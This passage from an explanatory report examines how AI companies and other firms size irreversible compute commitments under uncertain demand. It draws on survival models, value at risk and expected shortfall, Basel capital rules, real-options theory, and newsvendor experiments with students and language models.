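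The researchers then calculated which capacity gave the firm the best chance of surviving indefinitely. Even if the firm could set its capacity only once, the best choice was three for any starting capital between 30 and 543. If it could adjust each week, it should stay at three until it had saved nearly 500, which would take more than five years at an average profit of 1.76 a week.

The firm needed capital of 174 under the survival policy and 397 under the profit-maximising one to bring its chance of failure below one in 10,000. When capital was below about 20, the survival policy sometimes set capacity as high as seven, because a firm that was likely to fail anyway lost little by betting on a good week.

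These results explain why a sensible owner might refuse to expand, but the model probably overstates the value of caution for a company in a growing market. Demand in the model has the same distribution every week and doesn't depend on how many customers the firm has turned away, so a firm that stays small for five years loses no future demand to competitors. The model also assigns no value to profit beyond what survival requires. Archibald and colleagues recommended that a firm switch to maximising profit once it has enough capital that the choice no longer affects its survival, about 623 in this case.

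### Limited liability

A firm's owners may care less about its survival than its managers, employees and lenders do. Shareholders in a limited company can lose their investment, but they don't have to pay the company's remaining debts, so once it is insolvent, further losses fall on its creditors.

In *Oligopoly and Financial Structure*, Brander and Lewis (1986) modeled competition between two indebted firms. Each firm chooses how much to borrow and then how much to produce, before it knows what demand or costs will be. Extra output is usually more profitable in good conditions than in bad ones. In bad conditions the lenders take whatever the firm earns, so managers who act for the shareholders can ignore those outcomes. More debt widens the range of outcomes they can ignore, so they produce more. Brander and Lewis compared the firm to a football team that is losing late in the game and takes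 risks it would normally avoid.

The rival responds by producing less, which gives a firm a strategic reason to take on some debt. Lenders who foresee this will pay less for the firm's bonds, so the owners bear part of the cost when they borrow. After that, the managers have no further reason to protect the lenders.

This result is about output and may not fully apply to capacity, because Brander and Lewis assumed that each firm had already made its capital investment. They mentioned a possible opposite effect, in which heavily indebted firms invest less in physical capital because creditors would take it in a bankruptcy. That effect should be weaker for an AI company that rents its compute, since creditors would have fewer machines to seize.

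Bankruptcy costs don't necessarily make indebted firms more careful. In *Bankruptcy cost and the theory of oligopoly* (Brander and Lewis, 1988), firms that face a fixed cost of bankruptcy have an incentive to produce more as their debt rises. If the cost is proportional, output first falls and then rises with debt.

In the running example, limited liability has almost no effect under the original forecast. Owners who lost nothing when the firm became insolvent would commit $16 billion instead of $15.8 billion, because insolvency is unlikely at that level. Under the wider forecast, they would commit about $25.5 billion and accept a 41% chance of insolvency. Their average gain would rise from about $10 billion to $10.9 billion, while the average loss to the firm's creditors would rise from $1.2 billion to $4.3 billion.

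## How large the losses are beyond the percentile

Creditors' losses depend on how far revenue falls below the payments due, and the 10th percentile gives no information about that. Suppose two firms with no cash each commit $20 billion, the 10th percentile of their forecasts.

The first firm has the lognormal forecast from the running example. In the worst tenth of outcomes, its revenue averages about $17.1 billion, a shortfall of $2.9 billion. The second firm's forecast is the same above $20 billion, but in half of its worst tenth, a competitor takes most of its customers and revenue drops to $5 billion. In the other half, revenue is spread evenly between $17 billion and $20 billion. Its revenue across the worst tenth averages $11.75 billion, a shortfall of $8.25 billion.

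| | Lognormal forecast | Forecast with a possible collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile of revenue | $20bn | $20bn |
| Chance of insolvency with no cash | 10% | 10% |
| Average revenue in the worst tenth | $17.1bn | $11.75bn |
| Average shortfall in the worst tenth | $2.9bn | $8.25bn |
| Chance of insolvency with $5bn in cash | 1.8% | 5% |
| Cash needed for a 1% chance of insolvency | $6.2bn | $15bn |

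A limit based on the 10th percentile is the same for both firms, but their creditors would treat them differently. A firm that is $2 billion short on a $20 billion bill can probably find a lender or persuade its suppliers to wait. A firm with the same bill and $5 billion of revenue has much less to offer lenders and suppliers.

### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Banks have two standard measures for this problem. Value at risk is a percentile of losses. If *X* is the loss and α is a confidence level such as 90%, then

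VaR_α(*X*) = the smallest *x* for which P(*X* ≤ *x*) ≥ α.

Losses count upwards here, so a 90% value at risk corresponds to the 10th percentile of revenue. Expected shortfall, also called conditional value at risk, is the average loss in the outcomes beyond that point:

ES_α(*X*) = 1/(1 − α) × the integral of VaR_u(*X*) over *u* from α to 1.

Both firms have a 90% value at risk of zero, because each breaks even at the 10th percentile. Their 90% expected shortfalls are $2.9 billion and $8.25 billion. The spending limit described earlier, the 10th percentile of demand plus cash, is the same as requiring 90% value at risk not to exceed the firm's cash.

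A stricter rule would require a firm's cash to cover its expected shortfall, which accounts for the size of the worst losses but does not guarantee survival. With no cash, the first firm could then commit $17.1 billion, more than the $15.8 billion that maximises its expected profit. The second firm could commit only $11.75 billion. Its average profit would fall from about $11.6 billion to $10.4 billion, and it would still fail in a collapse, because $5 billion would not cover its $11.75 billion bill.

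### Combining two risks

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four properties that a sensible measure of risk should have. Value at risk lacks one of them, subadditivity, which Embrechts and Wang call the key difference between it and measures such as expected shortfall. A measure is subadditive if the risk of two positions held together is never greater than the sum of their separate risks:

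ρ(*X* + *Y*) ≤ ρ(*X*) + ρ(*Y*).

Suppose a company has two independent ventures, each with an 8% chance of losing $10 billion and no other possible loss. Each venture has a 90% value at risk of zero, because its chance of a loss is below 10%. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.92², or 15.4%, so the two together have a 90% value at risk of $10 billion.

Expected shortfall measures this risk better. The worst tenth of outcomes for one venture includes all of its 8% chance of losing $10 billion, so the average loss in that tenth, its expected shortfall, is $8 billion. The expected shortfalls of the two ventures add up to $16 billion, but the ventures held together have an expected shortfall of about $10.6 billion because both are unlikely to fail at once.

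A company could exploit this flaw to evade a value-at-risk limit by splitting its ventures into two subsidiaries that each pass, without removing any risk. Value at risk does not have this flaw at these confidence levels if losses follow a bell curve. The flaw arises when losses are rare and very large, like the collapse in the second firm's forecast.

### Finding the best plan

A measure is more useful if a firm can search for the plan that does best on it. In 2000, Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, presented a way to calculate value at risk and minimise expected shortfall at the same time. It rests on the formula

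ES_α(*X*) = the minimum over *t* of { *t* + E[max(*X* − *t*, 0)] ÷ (1 − α) }.

This is the newsvendor problem again, with *t* as the reserve set aside for losses. At α = 90%, each dollar of reserve costs $1, and each dollar of loss beyond the reserve costs $10. The critical ratio is therefore 0.9, and the best *t* is the 90% value at risk. For the second firm, setting aside $3 billion gives a total of $9 billion, while setting aside nothing gives $8.25 billion, which is the firm's expected shortfall.

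A firm can list thousands of possible demands and have a computer search for the best *t* and the best commitment together. This search is easy in many problems. Limiting value at risk instead can make the search harder, because the acceptable plans may fall into several separate regions. Expected shortfall is never smaller than value at risk, so a plan that keeps expected shortfall low also keeps value at risk low.

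A firm that only minimised expected shortfall would commit capital very cautiously. The first firm would commit only about $8.8 billion, enough to serve the 5th percentile of demand. Expected shortfall is much less restrictive as a limit on a firm that otherwise maximises profit.

### Why bank regulators changed measures

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, had based capital requirements for trading losses on a 99% value at risk, but banks' capital proved too small in the financial crisis. The Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) listed faults in value at risk, including the incentive it gave banks to take tail risks. A trading desk with a 0.8% chance of losing $1 billion, and no other possible loss, has a 99% value at risk of zero but a 97.5% expected shortfall of $320 million.

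The Basel Committee's *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2016) replaced 99% value at risk with 97.5% expected shortfall. The Committee chose 97.5% because it expected this level to capture about as much risk overall as the old measure. For a bell curve, 99% value at risk is 2.33 standard deviations above the average loss and 97.5% expected shortfall is 2.34.

National regulators have been slower. In March the Federal Reserve (2026) described a proposal to make the same replacement in the United States. It was preparing to finalise its Basel rules at the start of December, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. The measure matters most to banks that calculate requirements with their own models, which few trading desks are allowed to do. *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026)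 reported that a further reform was likely to increase the use of these models only slightly.

The practical gain may also be small. *An evaluation of the Basel III market risk proposals* (2013) compared the measures and found that expected shortfall was at most 10% higher, even when the model allowed for unusually frequent extreme losses. Its estimates were more volatile, although the Basel Committee had expected them to be generally more stable.

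The confidence level can matter as much as the measure. At the Basel levels, value at risk and expected shortfall are both about $6.2 billion for the first firm and both $15 billion for the second. The second firm's possible collapse has a 5% probability, so it affects the 99% value at risk but not the 90% one. A firm that plans for the 10th percentile could learn a good deal just by also asking its forecasters for the 1st.

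### The shortage of evidence about the tail

Forecasters may not have a good estimate of how large the losses are beyond the 10th percentile. They often misjudge the percentile itself, but after enough forecasts they can check it by counting how often results fell below it. An expected shortfall is harder to check because it also depends on how bad those results were, and the worst results are the rarest.

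Suppose a firm has 50 comparable past results, adjusted to today's scale, and five of them fall below $20 billion. If all five are $18 billion, the firm will estimate an expected shortfall of $2 billion. Changing one of the five to $5 billion more than doubles the estimate, to $4.6 billion, but leaves the share of results below $20 billion at 10%.

The second firm's forecast is just as fragile. If its chance of collapse were 2% instead of 5%, and the rest of its worst tenth still averaged $18.5 billion, its expected shortfall would be $4.2 billion instead of $8.25 billion. Nobody can tell a 2% chance from a 5% chance using a few years of sales in a new market, because a firm would expect one collapse in 50 years at 2% and one in 20 years at 5%.

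Expected shortfall is harder to estimate than the 10th percentile because it depends on the size of the worst losses. That is a good reason to distrust a precise estimate of it, but the firm is still exposed to those losses, so the difficulty is only a weak reason to prefer the percentile.

The Basel Committee responded by relying less on recent history. Banks must calculate expected shortfall as if markets were under severe stress, and under the 2013 proposal they had to search for a period of such stress in data going back at least to 2005. For risks with too little price data to model, the Committee required extra capital based on a stress scenario. A firm buying capacity in a young industry has no earlier crisis to study, but it can also use a stress scenario. It can choose a bad outcome, such as revenue of $5 billion, and work out how much cash it would need to survive. The firm doesn't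 need to know the exact probability of that outcome, but it still has to decide which outcomes are plausible enough to prepare for.

### When many firms share a tail

A lender or a government also needs to know whether several firms are likely to fail together. If ten firms each have a 10% chance of insolvency in a year, on average one will fail each year. That average doesn't depend on how closely the firms' fortunes are linked, but closer links make it more likely that many will fail in the same year.

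Suppose ten firms each have a one-in-ten chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the most likely result is a single failure, and the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the firms all depend on the same demand and fail under the same conditions, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten, and otherwise none do.

Most industries probably fall between these extremes. Suppose a slump comes one year in ten, and each firm has a 55% chance of failing in a slump year and a 5% chance in any other year. Each firm's overall chance of failing in a given year is still 10%.

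| Firms that fail in a year | Independent failures | Partly shared slump | Fully shared slump |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 54% | 90% |
| One | 39% | 28% | 0% |
| Two to four | 26% | 10% | 0% |
| Five or more | 0.2% | 7% | 10% |

A year in which at least half the firms fail comes about once in 600 years if the firms are independent, and about once in 14 years if they partly share a slump. A lender that had seen only a few good years could easily think the firms were independent when they were not.

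Value at risk can even make ventures look safer when they fail together. If the company with two ventures faced an 8% chance of losing both and no chance of losing only one, its 90% value at risk would fall from $10 billion to zero, but its expected shortfall would rise from $10.6 billion to $16 billion.

The Basel Committee warned that estimated correlations had been extremely unstable, particularly in times of stress, and that the benefits of diversification could disappear. It therefore limited the credit banks could take for diversification across broad types of risk by setting their requirement at an average of two figures, one that allows for diversification and one that adds up the separate risks. The same method would give about $13.3 billion for the two independent ventures. The Committee's evidence came from banks' trading portfolios, so it can't show how closely demand is linked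 among firms that buy capacity.

If a firm fails because its customers moved to a rival, the rival becomes stronger and may want the failed firm's capacity, but an industry-wide slump leaves no such buyer.

Suppose a firm has committed $20 billion to compute and its revenue is $16 billion. It uses $8 billion of the compute. If it can sublet the other $12 billion's worth for half its cost, it raises $6 billion, which more than covers its $4 billion shortfall. If a slump has cut the price to a tenth of cost, it raises $1.2 billion and is insolvent.

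Under the lognormal forecast, a firm that could always recover half the cost would have a 0.8% chance of insolvency, compared with 7.6% if it could recover only a tenth. A firm that uses the resale price of an ordinary year will therefore underestimate its risk if most of its bad years are bad for the whole industry. Banks made a similar mistake before the financial crisis. The rules were based on the assumption that they could sell or hedge any trading position within ten days, but when markets became illiquid they had to hold positions for much longer and took large losses.

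Lenders can also withdraw from a whole industry at once. If a firm with a $20 billion commitment counts on borrowing $5 billion when demand is low, it will estimate its chance of insolvency at 1.8%. If lenders refuse the whole industry whenever demand is that low, the chance is still 10%.

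## When waiting, staging or cancelling is possible

The firms in the examples so far order a year's compute once, before they know demand, and can't change the order. Real firms can often order part of what they expect to need and add the rest later, or pay a supplier for the right to cancel. A firm with these options needs a plan for responding to news about demand, which a single percentile can't provide. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) makes this point about electricity planners preparing for new data centres. Their main problem is how to sequence irreversible investments as information arrives.

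### The value of waiting

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10%.

If the firm builds now, it pays $800 for a factory whose sales are worth $1,100 on average in today's money, a gain of $300. If it waits a year, it gives up the first $100 of sales but can choose to build only if the price has risen. The factory would then be worth $1,650, for a gain of $850. The price has an even chance of rising, and the gain would come a year from now, so waiting is worth $386 today, $86 more than building at once.

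The firm's right to build resembles a call option, which lets an investor buy a share later at a fixed price. Economists call such rights real options. The firm gives up an option worth $386 when it builds, so the full cost of building now is $1,186, more than the factory is worth.

More uncertainty makes waiting more valuable. If the price could move to $175 or $25, building now would still gain $300, but waiting would gain $511. With the original price range, a factory that cost less than about $642 would be worth building immediately, because the lost year of sales would outweigh the chance to avoid a mistake.

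The value of waiting can be large. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found that under reasonable assumptions a firm should wait until a project's benefits are twice its costs. Pindyck (1986), in *Irreversible Investment, Capacity Choice, and the Value of the Firm*, considered a firm that can add capacity at any time but never sell it. In one of his examples, the firm should install 0.67 units, compared with 1.5 if future demand were certain and about 2.3 if it ignored the value of waiting. The usual conclusion of this research, which Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck summarised in a 1994 book, is that uncertainty reduces investment.

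### Ordering in stages

Firms rarely have to choose between ordering everything now and ordering nothing. Suppose the firm in the running example needs compute for five years. First-year demand follows the original forecast, with a 10th percentile of $20 billion and a 90th percentile of $50 billion, and demand stays at its first-year level for the remaining four years. For each dollar of compute the firm orders today, it must pay a dollar a year for all five years. The example ignores interest.

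If the firm can order only once, it should order $15.8 billion a year, as before, and will make an average of $60.7 billion over the five years. If it waits until it knows demand, it earns nothing in the first year but can then order exactly what it needs. The firm then makes $67.4 billion, provided the compute arrives immediately. It makes more, $76.8 billion, if it orders $11.2 billion now and adds to the order after a year.

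The first order is small because the two mistakes now have different costs. Ordering a dollar too little costs the firm a dollar of profit in the first year only, while ordering a dollar too much costs it a dollar in each of the five years. The critical ratio therefore falls from one half to one sixth, so the firm should start with enough capacity for about the 17th percentile of demand, even if bankruptcy is not a concern. If the firm has no cash, its chance of insolvency also falls, from 2.6% to 0.2%.

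If extra compute takes longer to arrive, a shortage lasts longer, so the firm should order more at the start. If a shortage lasts *S* years, the critical ratio is *S* ÷ (*S* + 5).

| Extra compute arrives | Best first order, per year | Percentile of demand it can serve | Average five-year profit | Average five-year profit if the firm waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of year 2 | $11.2bn | 17 | $76.8bn | $67.4bn |
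| Start of year 3 | $12.9bn | 29 | $71.6bn | $50.6bn |
| Start of year 4 | $14.1bn | 38 | $67.3bn | $33.7bn |
| Never | $15.8bn | 50 | $60.7bn | $0 |

A delay of one year is enough to make waiting worse than placing a single order today. The example also overstates the value of waiting, because it assumes that a firm with nothing to sell learns as much about demand as one with customers. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models companies deciding whether to adopt AI, distinguishes waiting from running a pilot. A pilot costs money, but the company learns from it and can still put off the larger commitment.

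### Long lead times

Lead time also changes how a firm should respond to uncertainty. The wider forecast of $10 billion to $100 billion lowers the best first order from $11.2 billion to $6.6 billion if extra compute arrives in year 2, but leaves it at $15.8 billion if extra compute never arrives. With higher margins, uncertainty can increase the order. If a dollar of compute served $5 of revenue, the wider forecast would raise the best first order from $7.7 billion to $10.3 billion if extra compute arrived only in year 4, but lower it from $6.0 billion to $5.6 billion if extra compute arrived in year 2.

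Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello (2000), in *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, found a similar pattern for an electric utility whose demand grows by an average of 350 megawatts a year. When plants took one year to build, a large increase in uncertainty delayed the next plant by about a year. When they took eight years, the same increase slightly hastened it. A utility that can build quickly can fix a shortage but not a surplus, so uncertainty gives it a reason to wait. That reason is weaker when building takes eight years, because the utility can't fix a shortage quickly either.

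*Investment and Uncertainty With Time to Build* (Marmer and Slade, 2018) explains another reason why uncertainty might hasten investment, which Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange proposed in 1996. A firm that waits for good news still has to build once the news arrives, so it misses the first years of high prices. A firm that has already started can benefit from good news, and it can limit its loss by abandoning the project if the news is bad. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, solved a modified version of the model and found that uncertainty always discouraged investment when lead times were short, but when they were long, it encouraged investment up to a point and discouraged it beyond that.

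Marmer and Slade tested the idea on American copper mines that opened between 1835 and 1986. They found that greater uncertainty encouraged investment and, for many mines, lowered the copper price at which owners decided to go ahead. Copper suits the theory well because mines take years to build but owners can postpone opening them, as several did in Chile when prices fell in 2013. Most studies of firms' total investment have found the opposite, so the copper result probably applies only to large projects that owners can abandon. A firm can't cheaply get out of a take-or-pay contract, which requires a minimum payment whether or not it uses the capacity.

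Fast growth may also weaken the case for waiting. *Implementation lag and the investment decision* (Sarkar and Zhang, 2013) found that longer lead times and greater uncertainty normally raise the return a firm should require before investing, but this can change if the investment is largely reversible or growth is fast enough.

Aid, Federico and colleagues (2014), in *Explicit investment rules with time-to-build and uncertainty*, pointed out that the positive effects of uncertainty in such models are very small and appear only under particular assumptions. They derived a simple rule for an electricity system that can't reverse its investments:

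committed capacity ≥ expected demand when new capacity is ready − discounting term − precautionary term.

Committed capacity includes plants under construction. The discounting term reflects that the system pays for a plant now but benefits later. The precautionary term allows for the risk that demand is lower than expected, and is larger when demand is more volatile.

Suppose demand grows by 3% a year with 10% volatility, the discount rate is 8%, and the lead time is eight years. Expected demand at the end of the lead time is then 27% above today's level, and the precautionary term is about 12% of expected demand. Before subtracting the discounting term, planners should therefore have enough capacity built or under way to serve 12% more than today's demand.

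Aid and colleagues concluded that when lead times are long, a mistake about the growth trend does much more harm than a mistake about volatility. This is a useful warning for any firm that spends most of its effort on the width of its forecast range. Their rule doesn't transfer easily to AI companies. It minimises the total cost to society and doesn't account for insolvency, and for steadily growing demand it requires a discount rate more than twice the growth rate. No plausible discount rate meets that condition for a company growing tenfold a year.

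A firm may not know the growth trend well enough to give it a probability distribution. *A Knightian Irreversible Investment Problem* (Ferrari, Li and Riedel, 2020) studies a firm that considers a range of growth rates and judges each plan by its worst case. In the paper's main example, the firm should invest as if the lowest growth rate in its range were the true one. This resembles planning for the low end of a forecast, but the firm in the model can add capacity instantly if it was too pessimistic.

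### Rivals

A firm that waits may lose its customers to a competitor. In *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing*, Spence (1977) argued that existing firms can keep competitors out by holding enough capacity to make entry unprofitable, even if they leave some of it idle. Capacity deters entry partly because it is irreversible, which also makes it dangerous when demand is low.

According to *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, university lecture notes from AUEB, Avinash Dixit pointed out in 1980 that this argument relied on a threat the existing firm would not want to carry out. If a competitor entered anyway, the firm might prefer to leave its spare capacity idle. Maskin (1999), in *Uncertainty and Entry Deterrence*, accordingly noted that only capacity the firm would use after entry deters competitors.

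Hartl, Kort and Wrzaczek (2025), in *Optimal entry deterrence under uncertainty*, give a simple version in which the price equals 1 minus the two firms' total capacity. Suppose it costs a newcomer 0.04 to enter, and neither firm has other costs. If the existing firm builds 0.5 units, the newcomer enters with 0.25 and the existing firm earns 0.125. If the existing firm builds 0.6 units, a fifth more, the newcomer can't make a profit and stays out, and the existing firm earns 0.24, almost twice as much.

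Deterring entry is harder when the existing firm doesn't know how strong its competitor is. Suppose the newcomer's entry cost is equally likely to be 0.04 or 0.01. The existing firm would need 0.8 units to be sure of keeping the newcomer out, and would earn 0.16. With 0.6 units, it would keep the newcomer out only half the time but earn more on average, 0.18. Hartl and colleagues found that this kind of uncertainty generally makes entry more likely. Maskin found that uncertainty about demand and costs also makes deterrence less attractive, because the existing firm has to build more to keep a competitor out.

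When rivals build early to get ahead of each other, waiting can lose its value for all of them. *Strategic Irreversible Investment* (Steg, 2024) shows that a few large firms following simple strategies can fall into a "preemption trap", where new investment earns nothing beyond its cost. If the firms can instead respond to each other's current capacity, the prospect of a response discourages them from building too much too early, and waiting keeps some of its value.

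Competition does not always cause a rush to build. Kardaras, Pavlis and Zervos (2025), in *A Dynamic Competitive Equilibrium Model of Irreversible Capacity Investment with Stochastic Demand*, modelled many small producers that can't reverse their investments. In equilibrium, each producer expands only when the price reaches a new high, so after a slump nobody invests until the price has passed its old peak. In the model, no producer is large enough to deter the others from investing, and investment takes effect immediately.

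None of these models gives much weight to the risk that a firm goes bankrupt while trying to get ahead.

### Paying for flexibility

A right to cancel lets a firm have more capacity without owing more in a bad year. In the one-year version of the running example, the firm has no cash and a binding order of $20 billion, the most it can commit to while keeping its risk of insolvency within 10%. It is considering another $5 billion of compute, which would let it serve demand of up to $50 billion. If that order were binding too, it would lower average profit by $3.3 billion and raise the chance of insolvency to 26%.

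If the firm could cancel the extra compute for free once it knew demand, ordering it would instead add $0.8 billion to average profit. The right to cancel saves $4.2 billion compared with a binding order, but the firm should pay at most $0.8 billion for that right, or about 17 cents per dollar of cancellable compute, because it could also choose not to order the extra compute.

Suppose the supplier charges 10 cents per dollar, which the firm owes whether or not it cancels. If the firm makes a binding order of *K* and a cancellable order of *Q*, pays a fee of *φ* per cancellable dollar and has cash *B*, then

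probability of insolvency = *F*(*K* + *φQ* − *B*),

where *F* is again the probability that demand falls below a given level. The firm can order $25 billion of compute, with $19.4 billion binding and $5.6 billion cancellable. If demand is low, it cancels and owes $20 billion including the fee, so its chance of insolvency is still 10%.

| Order | Owed if demand is low | Chance of insolvency | Capacity percentile | Average profit |
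|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20bn binding | $20bn | 10% | 74 | $11.0bn |
| $25bn binding | $25bn | 26% | 90 | $7.7bn |
| $19.4bn binding, $5.6bn cancellable | $20bn | 10% | 90 | $11.7bn |
| $10bn binding, $15bn cancellable | $11.5bn | 0.2% | 90 | $14.7bn |

At 10 cents, the firm does best with the last of these orders. It should make a binding order only for compute with less than a 10% chance of sitting idle, and pay for the right to cancel the rest.

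The supplier may not agree to such a low price. It would collect $1.5 billion in fees, and customers like this one would cancel $8.5 billion of compute on average, so the supplier would break even only if it could rent the cancelled compute to others for about 82 cents on the dollar. It couldn't do that in an industry-wide slump, so a supplier that expects cancellations all at once should charge much more.

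*Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites research that found a staged decision counts as a real option only if the firm has a credible right, a limited loss and a meaningful decision to make later. A right to cancel is worth very little if the firm must either use it before it knows demand or pay nearly the full price to cancel afterwards.

Short-term rentals are another way to pay for flexibility. Suppose the firm can rent extra compute after it knows demand, at $1.50 for what would cost $1 under a longer contract. Each dollar of compute it failed to order then costs it only 50 cents extra, and the critical ratio falls to one third. The firm should make a binding order of $13.6 billion and rent any more it needs. Its average profit would be $13.9 billion, compared with $12.1 billion without rentals, and its chance of insolvency would be 0.9%. But if demand is high across the industry, short-term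 rentals may cost far more than $1.50 or be unavailable.

Resale works like a right to cancel at a price not agreed in advance. Davis and Cairns (2015), in *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”*, examined the extreme case of an investment that a firm can fully reverse. The firm should invest once the project's cash flow covers the opportunity cost, which is roughly the interest on the money plus any loss in the asset's value while the firm owns it. It would have little reason to plan for a low percentile of demand several years ahead, because it could sell as soon as demand fell.

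## Experiments and surveys: how people choose and state low percentiles

The calculations so far assume that a firm knows its demand distribution and commits the amount its rule recommends, but people do neither reliably. In laboratory experiments, they order too close to average demand, even when the researchers tell them the exact distribution. In surveys, they state distributions that are much too narrow.

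### Ordering when the odds are known

Schweitzer and Cachon (2000), in *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution*, asked 34 business students at Duke University to order an imaginary product called a wodget. The students knew that demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. A wodget sold for 12 francs of play money, and leftover wodgets were worthless. For 15 rounds each wodget cost 3 francs, which made the critical ratio 0.75 and the best order 225. For another 15 rounds each cost 9 francs, which made the critical ratio 0.25 and the best order 75. A computer showed the students the possible profits from any order they were considering and, after each round, the demand and their profit.

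When students should have ordered 225 units, the 75th percentile of demand, they ordered 177 on average, the 59th. When they should have ordered 75, the 25th percentile, they ordered 134, the 45th. Researchers call this tendency to order too close to the middle of the demand range the pull-to-centre effect. The averages cover 33 students and exclude those whose data were lost to a computer error.

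The error was much more expensive when the margin was low. The students' average orders gave an expected profit 5% below the maximum at the high margin and 61% below it at the low one. A firm that orders too little of a very profitable product loses a few sales, but leftovers from ordering too much of a barely profitable one use up most of its profit.

The effect is easy to reproduce. Davis and Flicker (2023), in *Replication Report for "Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem"*, repeated the experiment with 40 students at each of two universities. Average orders were 196 and 131 at Cornell, and 178 and 134.5 at the University of Texas at Dallas. Zhang and Siemsen (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Newsvendor Experiments*, combined 24 papers and found the pull to centre very stable. Whether it was stronger at high or low margins varied a lot between studies, depending on details such as how likely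 losses were and whether subjects had software to help them.

In the running example, the pull to centre could endanger a firm with a low margin. When each dollar of compute serves $1.25 of revenue, the best commitment is $18.7 billion, as before. Suppose the firm's managers start from the compute needed to serve average demand of $33.7 billion, and move only a fifth of the way towards the best commitment, as the Duke students did at the low margin. They would commit $25.2 billion. The firm's average profit would fall from $3.9 billion to $2.7 billion, and its chance of insolvency if it held no cash would rise from 7% to 26%.

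A firm with a high margin would lose less. If each dollar of compute supported $5 of revenue and the managers moved about a third of the way, as the students did at the high margin, they would commit $7.4 billion instead of $8.5 billion and give up less than 2% of average profit.

A firm that committed no more than the 10th percentile of demand would stop at $20 billion, which would prevent most of the damage at the low margin. This limit works only if the firm's estimate of the 10th percentile is accurate.

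### Why people order too close to the average

Many obvious explanations fit only half the evidence. Risk-averse people and people who hate waste would order too little at both margins, while people who hate turning customers away would order too much at both.

Schweitzer and Cachon ran a second experiment to test whether prospect theory explains both errors, and the results contradicted it. The theory holds that people avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. Some students faced demand between 901 and 1,200, so no sensible order could lose money, and prospect theory predicts that they would order too little at both margins. They did order too little at the high margin, averaging 1,093 when the best order was 1,125, but at the low margin they ordered too much, averaging 1,022 when the best order was 975. All the students in this experiment had studied the newsvendor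 problem the year before, so training had not eliminated the errors.

Two explanations remained possible. People may start from average demand and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Or they may dislike a gap between their order and actual demand, so they order near the middle to keep it small.

The difference matters to a firm because a formula could help a manager who doesn't know how far to adjust, but one who dreads explaining a half-empty data centre or a long queue of customers has a reason to ignore it.

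A third possibility is that people react too strongly to the latest demand. *Newsvendor “Pull-to-Center” Effect* reproduced the pattern and explained individual orders with a learning model that gives extra weight to recent demand. Schweitzer and Cachon found some signs of this, but their students repeated the previous order 64% of the time, moved towards the latest demand 25% of the time, and moved away from it 11% of the time.

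### Experience

In most experiments, practice has helped very little. Bolton and Katok (2008) tested its effect in *Learning by Doing in the Newsvendor Problem*. According to Davis and Flicker's summary, the pull to centre persisted over 100 rounds. It also persisted when people had only three orders to choose from, when they could see what the other orders would have earned, and when they had to keep the same order for ten rounds at a time.

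A later experiment by Cary Deck and co-authors, *Experience Minimizes the Pull-to-Center Effect in Newsvendor Decisions*, had more success. Subjects set an inventory level and watched demand play out almost continuously. They saw a new result every few seconds, and hundreds in all, according to Culverhouse College of Business' *Why We Get Inventory Wrong and How to Get It Right*. The pull to centre shrank substantially and may have disappeared. People seemed to learn more from seeing many results of the same order than from trying many different orders. With only a few results, one lucky draw can make a bad order look good.

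A firm that orders data centres once a year would need centuries to collect that much experience. Its managers could practise on a simulation, and Deck and co-authors found that the learning carried over to slower versions of the task. But to build the simulation, someone has to specify the demand distribution, which the firm doesn't know.

### What students and small stakes cannot show

The students had very little financial reason to try hard. Schweitzer and Cachon paid only one of them, chosen at random, at a rate of $1 for 300 francs. If chosen, a student who placed the average orders in every round could expect to earn about $6 less than one who placed the best orders. Because each student had a 1-in-34 chance of being chosen, the pull to centre reduced a student's expected pay by only about 17 cents.

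People with more at stake make similar errors, though the evidence is thinner. Davis and Flicker cite a 2012 experiment in which professional purchasing managers also ordered too close to the average. Schweitzer and Cachon describe Fisher and Raman's 1996 study of a fashion manufacturer whose managers consistently ordered less than an algorithm recommended. The algorithm raised profits by about 60%. The manufacturer's orders were real commitments, but a season's clothes are a much smaller commitment than five years of compute.

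The wodget experiments also leave out insolvency. A student who lost money in one round still played the next, so these experiments can't show how people behave when one bad year could bankrupt them. They might become more careful, or they might gamble, as the start-ups with very little capital did in the survival models. Zhang and Siemsen found that the likelihood of losses changes the pattern of errors, so the threat of insolvency probably affects decisions too.

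### Language models on the same task

A firm could instead ask a language model to choose the order quantity. In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) gave three models the wodget task, with 15 rounds at each margin and ten repetitions.

| | Average order at high margin (best: 225) | Average order at low margin (best: 75) |
|---|---|---|
| Duke students | 177 | 134 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 |
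| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 |

The models hardly responded to the margin. At the low margin, GPT-4's error was 70% larger than the students'. The errors persisted when the prompt included the formula for the best order.

Liu and colleagues' results only weakly support their conclusions that GPT-4 was the least rational of the three models because it overthinks, and that GPT-4o was close to optimal. GPT-4o still ordered more than twice the best amount at the low margin. It came very close to the best orders when demand followed a lognormal distribution, but those were 165 and 135, so a model that always ordered about the average would also have done well.

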